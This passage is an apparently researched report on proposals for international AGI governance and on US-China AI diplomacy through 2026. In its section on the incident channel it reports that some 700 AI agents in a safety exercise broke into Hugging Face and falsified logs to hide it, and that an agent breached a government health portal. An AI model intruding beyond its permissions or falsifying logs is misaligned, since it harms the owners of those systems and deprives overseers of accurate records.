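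| A halt | Nobody builds it | The US and China at first | Existing AI only | Sanctions, then disruption of their projects |

### Intelsat from 1964 to 2001

Intelsat, whose protected market kept the Symphonie satellites from being used commercially, built the first worldwide satellite network for telephone and television. In 1962 Congress created a company, COMSAT, to set up the network with other countries, though the United States could have done it alone. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, explains that the American government wanted a victory over the Soviet Union in space and more influence in poor countries. It also feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a monopoly that served only rich countries.

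In August 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements. Each member's share of the votes depended on its expected use, estimated from telephone traffic, which gave the United States 60.1%. Its share would fall as new members joined, but never below 50.5%, so nothing could pass without American consent.

Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed 12.5% of the vote from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so the United States normally needed some European support. To stop the Europeans from blocking budgets, contracts or launches indefinitely, the requirement for these decisions fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement, so those three countries could meet it without Europe. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

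Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered the world by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. The Europeans had accepted American control partly because they could renegotiate it. The permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 capped the American share at 40% and required COMSAT to give up managing the system.

The Soviet Union set up a rival, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it stayed small, and Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for over a decade. Regional satellites and fibre-optic cables later took much of its business. By 2001 the Cold War was over, rich countries had lost interest in supporting Intelsat, and its members privatised it.

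Hadshar and MacAskill see Intelsat as proof that governments can jointly build a technology of commercial and strategic importance. It shows that a leading country will sometimes share control when doing so helps it, and that a small group can reach agreement in two years. It is weaker evidence about dangerous technologies. Armed forces built their own satellites outside Intelsat, and the rival Intersputnik network did no harm, whereas even a small rival AI project might. Intelsat also gave its members free access to its inventions and technical data, which a project guarding powerful AI could hardly do.

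### MacAskill's version for AGI

MacAskill based a plan on this history in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which includes a draft treaty. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and four countries important to the chip industry: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Taiwan would not be a founder, because MacAskill wants China to join too, but it could join later. According to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), the project would keep most of the advantages of being international even if the United States ran it from day to day and other countries had a real say in only a few decisions.

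The project would hire one or more existing AI companies and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. Under the draft treaty, members would need the project's approval to train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations, and would have to let the project check that the model could not do much to automate AI research. MacAskill accepts that the extra money would bring AGI sooner, but thinks this is worth it because a project with a large lead could pause for months at a dangerous stage without being overtaken.

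The United States would own 52% of the shares, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries "in good standing", and the project would sell the remaining 23% in stages to other countries, companies and individuals. Only countries could vote. The United States could therefore decide ordinary questions alone, but major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or what values to give it, would need two-thirds of the votes.

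Suppose the project has just opened and the members vote on whether to publish a model's weights. The founders hold 67% of the shares and nobody else has bought any. The United States holds 52 of those 67 percentage points, which gives it 78% of the votes, so under the draft treaty it could publish the weights even if all the other founders objected. Its share of the votes would fall only if other governments bought shares. The table assumes that the 10% for countries in good standing carries no votes, since the draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership.

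| Buyers of the remaining 23% | American share of votes | Could the US pass a major decision alone? |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 78% | Yes |
| Governments buy 10 points, companies 13 | 68% | Yes |
| Governments buy all of it | 58% | No, but it needs only 8 of the other countries' 38 points |

MacAskill's explanation of the plan adds a condition that his draft treaty omits, which is that two-thirds of the founders must also agree to a major decision. That means six of the nine, so any four of America's partners, such as Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, could together stop the weights from being published. They could not pass a decision on their own, because the United States always has a majority. Much of what the plan offers American allies therefore depends on this omitted condition.

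Votes are of little use if the United States can seize the finished system and ignore them. To prevent this, half of the project's chips would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. The project would also encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could decrypt them unless six founders agreed. The draft treaty divides the chips but doesn't mention the kill switches or the split weights.

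In a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter version of the plan, MacAskill concedes that the United States might refuse the kill switches. He suggests that each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy them if the others broke the agreement. Splitting the weights protects them only while they are stored. Chips have to hold the working model in memory to run it, so once the founders had approved its use, the country hosting those chips might be able to copy it.

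### What China would be offered

A country outside the project would be in good standing if it had not trained a model above the limit without permission and had not attacked members, for instance by hacking them. It could then pay to use some of the project's models, trade in AI products and receive part of the profits. Members would promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty. They would cut off AI-related trade with any country not in good standing.

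Half of the 10% reserved for these countries would be divided equally among them, and the other half by population. If every country qualified, China would get about 0.9% of the project's shares. The members would decide which countries were in good standing, so China could lose its shares through a vote in which it had no part.

China could also join and buy shares, but if it bought the entire 23%, it would have only about 26% of the votes. The founders would have the other 74%, enough to pass any major decision. For China, this is a poor reason to give up a large AI programme of its own, unless it expects to lose the race. MacAskill replies in effect that the most likely alternative is American control with no share for anyone else. But he lists as a disadvantage that this design is more likely than a project led by the United Nations to leave China out, and so to lead to racing or conflict.

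He also admits that more participants could make secrets harder to keep. The five English-speaking founders have long experience of sharing secrets with each other, but the plan adds four governments, the contractors, and data centres in several countries. Splitting the weights would not protect the methods used to train a model, because an engineer can remember them and take them elsewhere.

### A project that becomes a government

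Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains why the voting rules might matter a great deal. If AGI quickly improved itself into superintelligence, the project that controlled it might be able to automate most of the economy, disarm other countries and prevent anyone else from building superintelligence. The project would then be a world government, even if no one had intended to create one.

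Forethought thinks this possibility strengthens the case for a project led by several democratic governments instead of one government or a company. It favours fixed voting shares, because a country could otherwise use AI to multiply its population, perhaps with digital citizens, and outvote the rest. It also doubts that including the whole world would add much. It argues that going from one ruler to a hundred million people with a say is a far larger step than going from hundreds of millions to eight billion. The nine proposed founding countries have about 9% of the world's population, and people elsewhere may disagree that including them would add little.

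The plan's interim terms are also harder to trust if the project might become a government. The draft treaty calls for permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. In 1964 the United States accepted less influence later in return for early control because it expected its lead in satellites to shrink. If AGI makes the US lead grow, the country will have little reason to give up votes five years later. Countries outside the project would also find it hard to trust the promise to respect their sovereignty, since nobody would be strong enough to enforce it.

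MacAskill supports his own plan only tentatively. He worries that such an unusual organisation might make worse decisions and concentrate power more than well-regulated companies would, a danger that Hadshar and Davidson also saw in a single Western project. In the newsletter version, he writes that he has become more hesitant since drafting the plan. He now thinks it more likely that the gains from AI improving itself will be fairly modest, and that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to solve AI misalignment. He expects many details to be wrong, and Forethought does not plan to continue the work. He still thinks the details are worth drafting in case a sudden political change makes such a project possible.

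### Joint laboratories

CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, is a more equal model. Its members pay roughly according to national income but have one vote each, and its convention requires it to publish its results and stay out of military work. Publishing suits particle physics because discoveries such as the Higgs boson can't be used to make weapons. An AI laboratory that published its results would give its methods to every rival.

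In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) doubted that a "CERN for AGI" could keep secrets if its staff came from all over the world and some had diplomatic protection. The project could limit sensitive work to a few trusted people, but it would then lose some of the equality that made CERN attractive. Bostrom thought China might be more willing to give up its own projects for an international laboratory than for an American company. But the laboratory would not stop others from competing with it. CERN has the largest particle collider partly because nobody else wants to pay for one, whereas companies are already spending enormous sums on AI.

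Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a laboratory that would be the only place in the world where anyone could legally develop advanced AI. They suggest a limit of 10²⁴ operations for everyone else, about a twentieth of what training GPT-4 is thought to have taken. Members would make cloud-computing companies enforce the limit and would refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out. *Taking control* (2023) recommends the same consortium, arguing that a worldwide limit on compute would free it from having to race.

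MAGIC would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4 and try to build equally capable ones that it could prove were safe. It would move on to stronger models only if it succeeded. Members would share the benefits, such as new medicines, which cost little to pass on once discovered.

MAGIC's scientists would work offline and know only their own part of the research. They would undergo background checks and monitoring of their private lives, and could go to prison for leaking. As evidence that this can work, Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people and hid its purpose from the public, though not from Soviet spies. A theft from MAGIC might be especially dangerous because, according to the paper, techniques for getting the same ability from smaller models could make the largest existing ones much more powerful.

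The paper proposes letting every country join the ban but having only a few people do the most advanced research. China would want to know whether its scientists would be among them. The paper suggests selecting the researchers by expertise, security checks and, as far as possible, nationality, and basing the project at a neutral site such as Singapore. But it gives no voting rule, so a government would have to decide whether to close its own projects before knowing how much say it would have in the only one left. It also does not address whether governments would agree to the ban.

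### Shares in companies

Bostrom's own model, Open Global Investment, is much closer to the present arrangement. One or more companies would develop AGI under the laws of a host country, probably the United States, and people and governments everywhere, including those of rivals such as China, could buy shares. He suggests a limit of perhaps 20% for any one country. Foreign investors would have less reason to sabotage the project, and rich American investors would have a reason to oppose nationalisation.

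Bostrom argues that shares may be safer than treaties. The United States broke its wartime promise of atomic cooperation with Britain, but its constitution requires compensation when the government takes property, even from foreigners. He admits that emergency laws have allowed the US government to freeze or seize foreign assets. In 2022 the United States and its allies froze about $300 billion of Russia's central-bank reserves, which probably makes China less confident that its shares would be safe. His other proposed safeguards include data centres in several countries and a switch that lets a large enough group of governments halt them.

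He also argues that the model would be fairer than an American national project, which would exclude nearly 96% of the world's people from ownership. But owning shares does not guarantee control. In his illustration, class A shares have one vote each and class C shares have 1,000. If 1% of the shares were class C and the rest class A, the class C owners would have about 91% of the votes.

A critic who had turned down an early chance to invest in the AI company Anthropic objected that the model would reward founders and early investors for making the world more dangerous. Someone replied in the same online discussion that both groups had invested under the existing rules, and that governments could still tax very large gains.

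Open Global Investment probably makes secrets easier to keep than a joint laboratory does, because shareholders do not need to see the code, but it does less to prevent a race. Bostrom concedes that China might continue its own programme even if it owned many shares and trusted the United States to respect them, since American export rules could still deny it the best AI. He claims only that investment might make China's effort smaller or less urgent. Investment might do more if everyone could see that racing was extremely dangerous.

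### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes leaving ownership unchanged and creating an International AI Organization to certify countries, rather than companies, based on how well they regulate their developers. Certified countries could ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries. Civil aviation has a similar system, in which an international body audits how well governments supervise their airlines, and American regulators bar airlines of countries that fall short from adding flights to the United States.

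China could join a certification system without closing its AI companies or sharing their secrets, so it would have less reason to refuse than it would with MAGIC. For the same reason, certification would not end the race, though common standards might limit how much competitors could cut corners. The system would not cover military AI.

The import ban would also be hard to enforce, because a customs officer cannot tell whether uncertified AI helped to design a shirt. Governments could instead refuse all imports from an uncertified country, but doing this to China would mean a trade war, and most governments would probably look for a reason to grant the certificate.

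### A treaty to build nothing

The remaining design does not include a joint project. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute present a draft agreement that would stop countries from building superintelligence, possibly for decades. They object to joint projects because nobody, including an international body, yet knows how to make superintelligence safe.

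The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, which could later admit other countries. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban would have covered the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could keep using existing models.

Under the agreement, nobody could keep computing power equal to more than 16 H100 chips outside a monitored site. At 400 trillion operations a second per chip, the speed assumed in earlier calculations, 16 chips would take about 18 days to reach the lower limit and five years to reach the upper one. The agreement would also restrict some AI research, including work on better training methods.

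This design offers China the most equal position of them all, because China would have a founding seat beside the United States and the American lead would end. That makes it harder to win support for the design in Washington. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the lead among the drawbacks, along with the loss of useful AI and some risk of strengthening authoritarian rule. Spies would have no central laboratory to steal from, but inspections could expose sensitive information.

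By one estimate, an American pause would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a halt by the United States and China alone might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. The agreement would therefore have to cover every country. Members would first offer reluctant countries security and access to permitted AI, then threaten them with sanctions, and disrupt their AI projects if nothing else worked.

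*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) quotes a similar treaty, which it discusses together with the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The treaty's first article requires members to "assist, or not impede" reasonable measures to prevent such development in countries that have not joined. Signatories could therefore act against data centres in a country that never signed, and that country might well regard this as an attack.

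The same paper finds that the book argues much less fully for its remedy than for the danger. To justify the treaty, its supporters have to show that a treaty is the best way to avoid catastrophe and that governments must adopt it now. On timing, Scher and colleagues argue that the chips will be harder to track once more countries can make them, and that AI may begin to speed up its own development. They concede that governments lack the political will for a halt today and propose building up to it in stages.

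## National AI programmes and what governments have agreed

No government has adopted any of these designs. The United States and China are each backing their own AI industries, and smaller countries are starting programmes to avoid depending on either.

These programmes have grown in roughly the same way. Leaders declare that their country is in a race, find money and electricity for it, and restrict what rivals can buy. The rivals then respond with programmes of their own. It is hard to say which country started the current race. China announced in July 2017 that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030. That was more than five years before the United States restricted China's supply of chips, but American companies were already ahead when China made the announcement.

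### The American programme

In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which said the United States was in "a race to achieve global dominance". It argued that the country with the largest AI industry would set technical standards for everyone else and gain economically and militarily. The plan recommended more than 90 actions, including faster permits for data centres, sales of complete packages of American chips and software to friendly countries, and efforts to counter Chinese influence in international bodies.

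Private companies provide most of the money. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners joined President Trump to announce Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres over four years. On the day the Action Plan came out, Trump ordered agencies to speed up approval of data centres needing more than 100 megawatts, enough to run about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which he called "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The Department of Energy is to connect the supercomputers and scientific data of its national laboratories and use them to train AI for research on problems such as nuclear fusion. Within a month, 24 organisations had agreed to take part, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The comparison is misleading, because the government owned the bomb and everything that went into it,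 whereas private companies still own the leading AI models.

The companies have also set many of the limits on who can use those models. OpenAI began blocking Chinese developers from its models in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they were based. The Biden administration had planned to require licences for exporting the weights of the most powerful unpublished models, but the Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply. The Trump administration has relied more on chip controls. It extended them on 16 November 2026 to make it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips in foreign data centres, which they can use to train models as well as they could with their own chips.

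### China's programme and its new organisation

China has more electricity to spare than the United States. In 2024 it added about 430 gigawatts of generating capacity, roughly nine times as much as the United States, though most of this was solar and wind, which on average produce far less than their full capacity. In August 2025 the Chinese government set out a plan for using AI throughout the economy, with a target for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach 70% of their potential users by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The plan contains little about being the first to build superintelligence.

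China presents itself abroad as the country that wants to share AI. Three days after the American plan appeared, Premier Li Qiang warned in Shanghai that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. He put forward a Global AI Governance Action Plan, which gave the United Nations the main role and promised help for poorer countries. He also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

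Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement on 16 July 2026 to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai. According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), it aims to promote cooperation and make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended. Arab48's *بقيادة صينية* (2026) reports that the founders included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries.

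WAICO is an intergovernmental organisation with a permanent seat, so it resembles an international administration more closely than anything else in AI does. But the aims that Xinhua lists do not include owning, licensing or inspecting anything. Its founders make up only about 15% of the UN's members and do not include the United States, which has the strongest AI companies. WAICO may still be useful to governments that want training or cheap access to models, and it gives China a forum in which the United States has no vote.

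### Middle powers and "sovereign" AI

Governments call AI "sovereign" when they believe they could keep using it if a foreign supplier cut them off. In January 2025 Britain promised to expand its publicly owned AI computing capacity twentyfold by 2030. The next month the European Commission set out to raise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for very large data centres.

In August 2025 the South Korean government chose five teams to build Korean models and planned to eliminate the weaker teams in stages. In January 2026 it dropped Naver, the country's largest internet company, after finding that Naver had reused part of a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The government seems more willing to rely on American hardware. In October 2025 Nvidia agreed to supply more than 260,000 chips to the government and four large companies.

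A country with its own data centres and a model in its own language is only partly independent. It could keep using them for some years after a dispute with the United States, but it could not replace the chips. That is probably a sensible level of protection for most middle powers, since a complete chip industry would cost far more and might well fail.

Their programmes would still complicate any worldwide limit. Even if South Korea's 260,000 chips ran only at the speed assumed earlier for the older H100, together they could reach 10²⁷ operations, the limit in MacAskill's plan, in less than four months. The chips belong to several owners and nobody has announced such a run, but an agreement between the United States and China alone would leave South Korea free to attempt one.

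### Whether a lead is safer than a shared project

Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI". His government fears that rules written by many countries would hold back a very useful technology. Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. But he also says that AI has some bad elements and that "we have to watch it".

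American officials also cite security as a reason to keep American companies ahead. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

The case for an American lead is good even if one does not trust the government's motives. A country that is well ahead can stop to test a dangerous model without being overtaken, as it can in the race models. Fewer people need to know its methods. It can also decide to share the technology later, whereas a country that has taught its methods to a rival in a joint project cannot take them back.

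But a lead makes AI safer only if the leader is willing to slow down and let it shrink. By the estimate mentioned earlier, a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, so the United States could pause three times for two months each before the countries were level. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) recounts that when Trump agreed to the AI talks with China in September, he also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. If preserving the lead is always a reason not to slow down, the lead will never be used to make AI safer.

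A lead in AI can make talks easier, at least for the country that has it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought Trump's confidence that the US was ahead gave him more freedom to approve discussions with China, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The US lead also gives China a reason to keep building. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said China was still close enough to believe it could catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

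China says that the UN should be at the centre of a fair system and that China and the United States should deal with each other as equals. A foreign ministry spokesman repeated this on 28 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026), and said China was willing to keep talking to the United States. This position suits China, which is behind and would gain from sharing and from any rules that slowed the leader, but that doesn't make it wrong. Countries that one government can cut off from the best chips have a reasonable complaint. Chinese companies have given many of them models to use by publishing the weights, but nobody can withdraw such a model if it turns out to be dangerous.

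### What the UN and the companies have done

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts summarise the evidence each year but may not prescribe policies, and their mandate excludes military uses. The Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. It scheduled the first two meetings of the Dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

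The panel could help governments agree on how dangerous AI is, which matters a great deal if the race models are right. But neither the panel nor the Dialogue requires anyone to do anything, and the government with the most important AI companies objects to the panel's existence.

Some of the pressure to slow down has come from inside the industry. In July 2026 employees of AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, followed with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he proposed three steps:

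- AI companies would let independent evaluators work inside them.
- The companies would coordinate how fast they advance.
- Governments would cooperate worldwide.

Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, the one step it could take alone. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the essay and promised to match that commitment. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown, and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model over safety concerns.

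Evaluators could discover that a company was cutting corners, but the company would slow down only if it listened to them. Amodei's second step would do more but is much harder to take. Rivals that agree to hold back a product can look like a cartel under American competition law, so they might need the government's permission. The agreement would also have to include Meta, and eventually the Chinese companies.

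The White House then produced its own accord, which Trump signed on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the accord morally binding, but no court can enforce it, and it sets no limit on what the companies may build. It may still improve on separate company policies, because outsiders can compare six companies that have made the same promises.

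Meta's position may be shifting. VOA reports that Alexandr Wang, the company's chief AI officer and a co-author of the MAIM proposal, published an essay on 22 November doubting that people could stay in control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. He urged researchers to leave the "default path". Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, responded by calling for a pause in advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. Neither announced a step that would bind Meta.

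### The talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Bessent led the American side and Vice-Premier He Lifeng the Chinese side. Later that month Xi Jinping visited Washington, and the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

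ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both countries' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one says "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, where the Chinese one says "AI". Neither announcement defined what counts as an incident.

A recent case shows why a channel might be useful. In July, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power grid, Beijing might reasonably take it for an attack by the American government. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, thought it was unclear how either side could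 assure the other that such a breach was not a government attack.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the United States and China would first need laws requiring companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on which incidents to report to each other, and probably employ technical staff to do it. California passed such a law in 2025, but it gives developers 15 days to report most incidents. Even a duty to report immediately only helps once the company knows what has happened. By OpenAI's account, the attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and the company did not realise until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. If Beijing had asked about the attack during that week, an American official could truthfully have said that he knew nothing about it.

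Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new American chip rules. China's foreign and commerce ministries had objected to the rules, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control. The next day Bessent said the presidents had agreed that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions".

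Those two statements differ, since a drone that chose its own target in a border skirmish would violate the first but perhaps not the second. VOA notes that the governments did not mention the understanding in any written statement after the talks. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that China's account of the meeting included no limits on military systems. It also raises the question of whether a commander would have to confirm each strike or could approve a whole operation at once. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden had agreed that people should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers many more weapons, but nobody has explained what it forbids.

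The US and Chinese governments had set the next round of their AI dialogue for 27 November and were preparing it through their trade talks, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. No result had attracted much notice by early December. Linking AI to trade helps by giving the dialogue regular meetings and senior officials. But a dispute over tariffs or chips could interrupt the safety talks, and the current trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027.

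Relations between the armed forces have improved more visibly. Officials from the two defence ministries met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication, and a second group met in Shanghai later that month to discuss dangerous encounters at sea. On 1 December Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, said the United States was "not pursuing the strangulation of China" (The Korea Times, *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*, 2026), though it still insisted on a favourable balance of power in the region. Trump and Xi were due to meet for the fourth time that year at the G20 summit in Miami later in December.

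### Which regime AI has today

AI still has only national and private rules. The table compares the main steps described so far with the European Union's AI Act, which applies in 27 countries.

| Step | Who accepted it | Main promise or duty | Penalty for breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel and Dialogue | Most UN members | Yearly reports and meetings | None |
| WAICO | 29 countries | Cooperation on AI | None announced |
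| Independent evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI | Let outsiders work inside the company | Bad publicity |
| White House accord | Six American companies | Controls, an auditor and a board committee | Bad publicity |
| Incident channel | United States and China | Tell each other about AI incidents | None announced |
| Military understanding | United States and China, according to Bessent | Keep people involved in major operations | None announced |
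| EU AI Act | Law in 27 countries | Assess the largest models for serious risks and report incidents | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover |

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a binding international regime. It applies to any company that sells its models in the EU, including American and Chinese companies, and its strictest duties apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. But a company can avoid the Act by staying out of the European market. The Act also does not cover military AI, and it cannot stop the American or Chinese government from building AI for its own use.

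If Trump and Xi wrote down their military understanding, it would resemble the Biological Weapons Convention, which is a ban without inspectors. Compliance would be even harder to check, because an investigator who recovered a drone might be unable to tell whether a person had approved its last strike. The incident channel is easier to maintain, since it would not require either country to give up anything and each has its own reasons to avoid a war over an accident.

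Neither country has agreed to let the other's inspectors, or anyone else's, into its data centres. The nearest thing to inspection is an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release, which Bessent said on 10 November he expected from the dialogue. If the two countries used the same tests, each would at least understand what the other meant by a safe model, but would still have to trust the results the other reported. Chan thought an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", and McGuire suspected that September's modest results were already close to the most the two governments could achieve.
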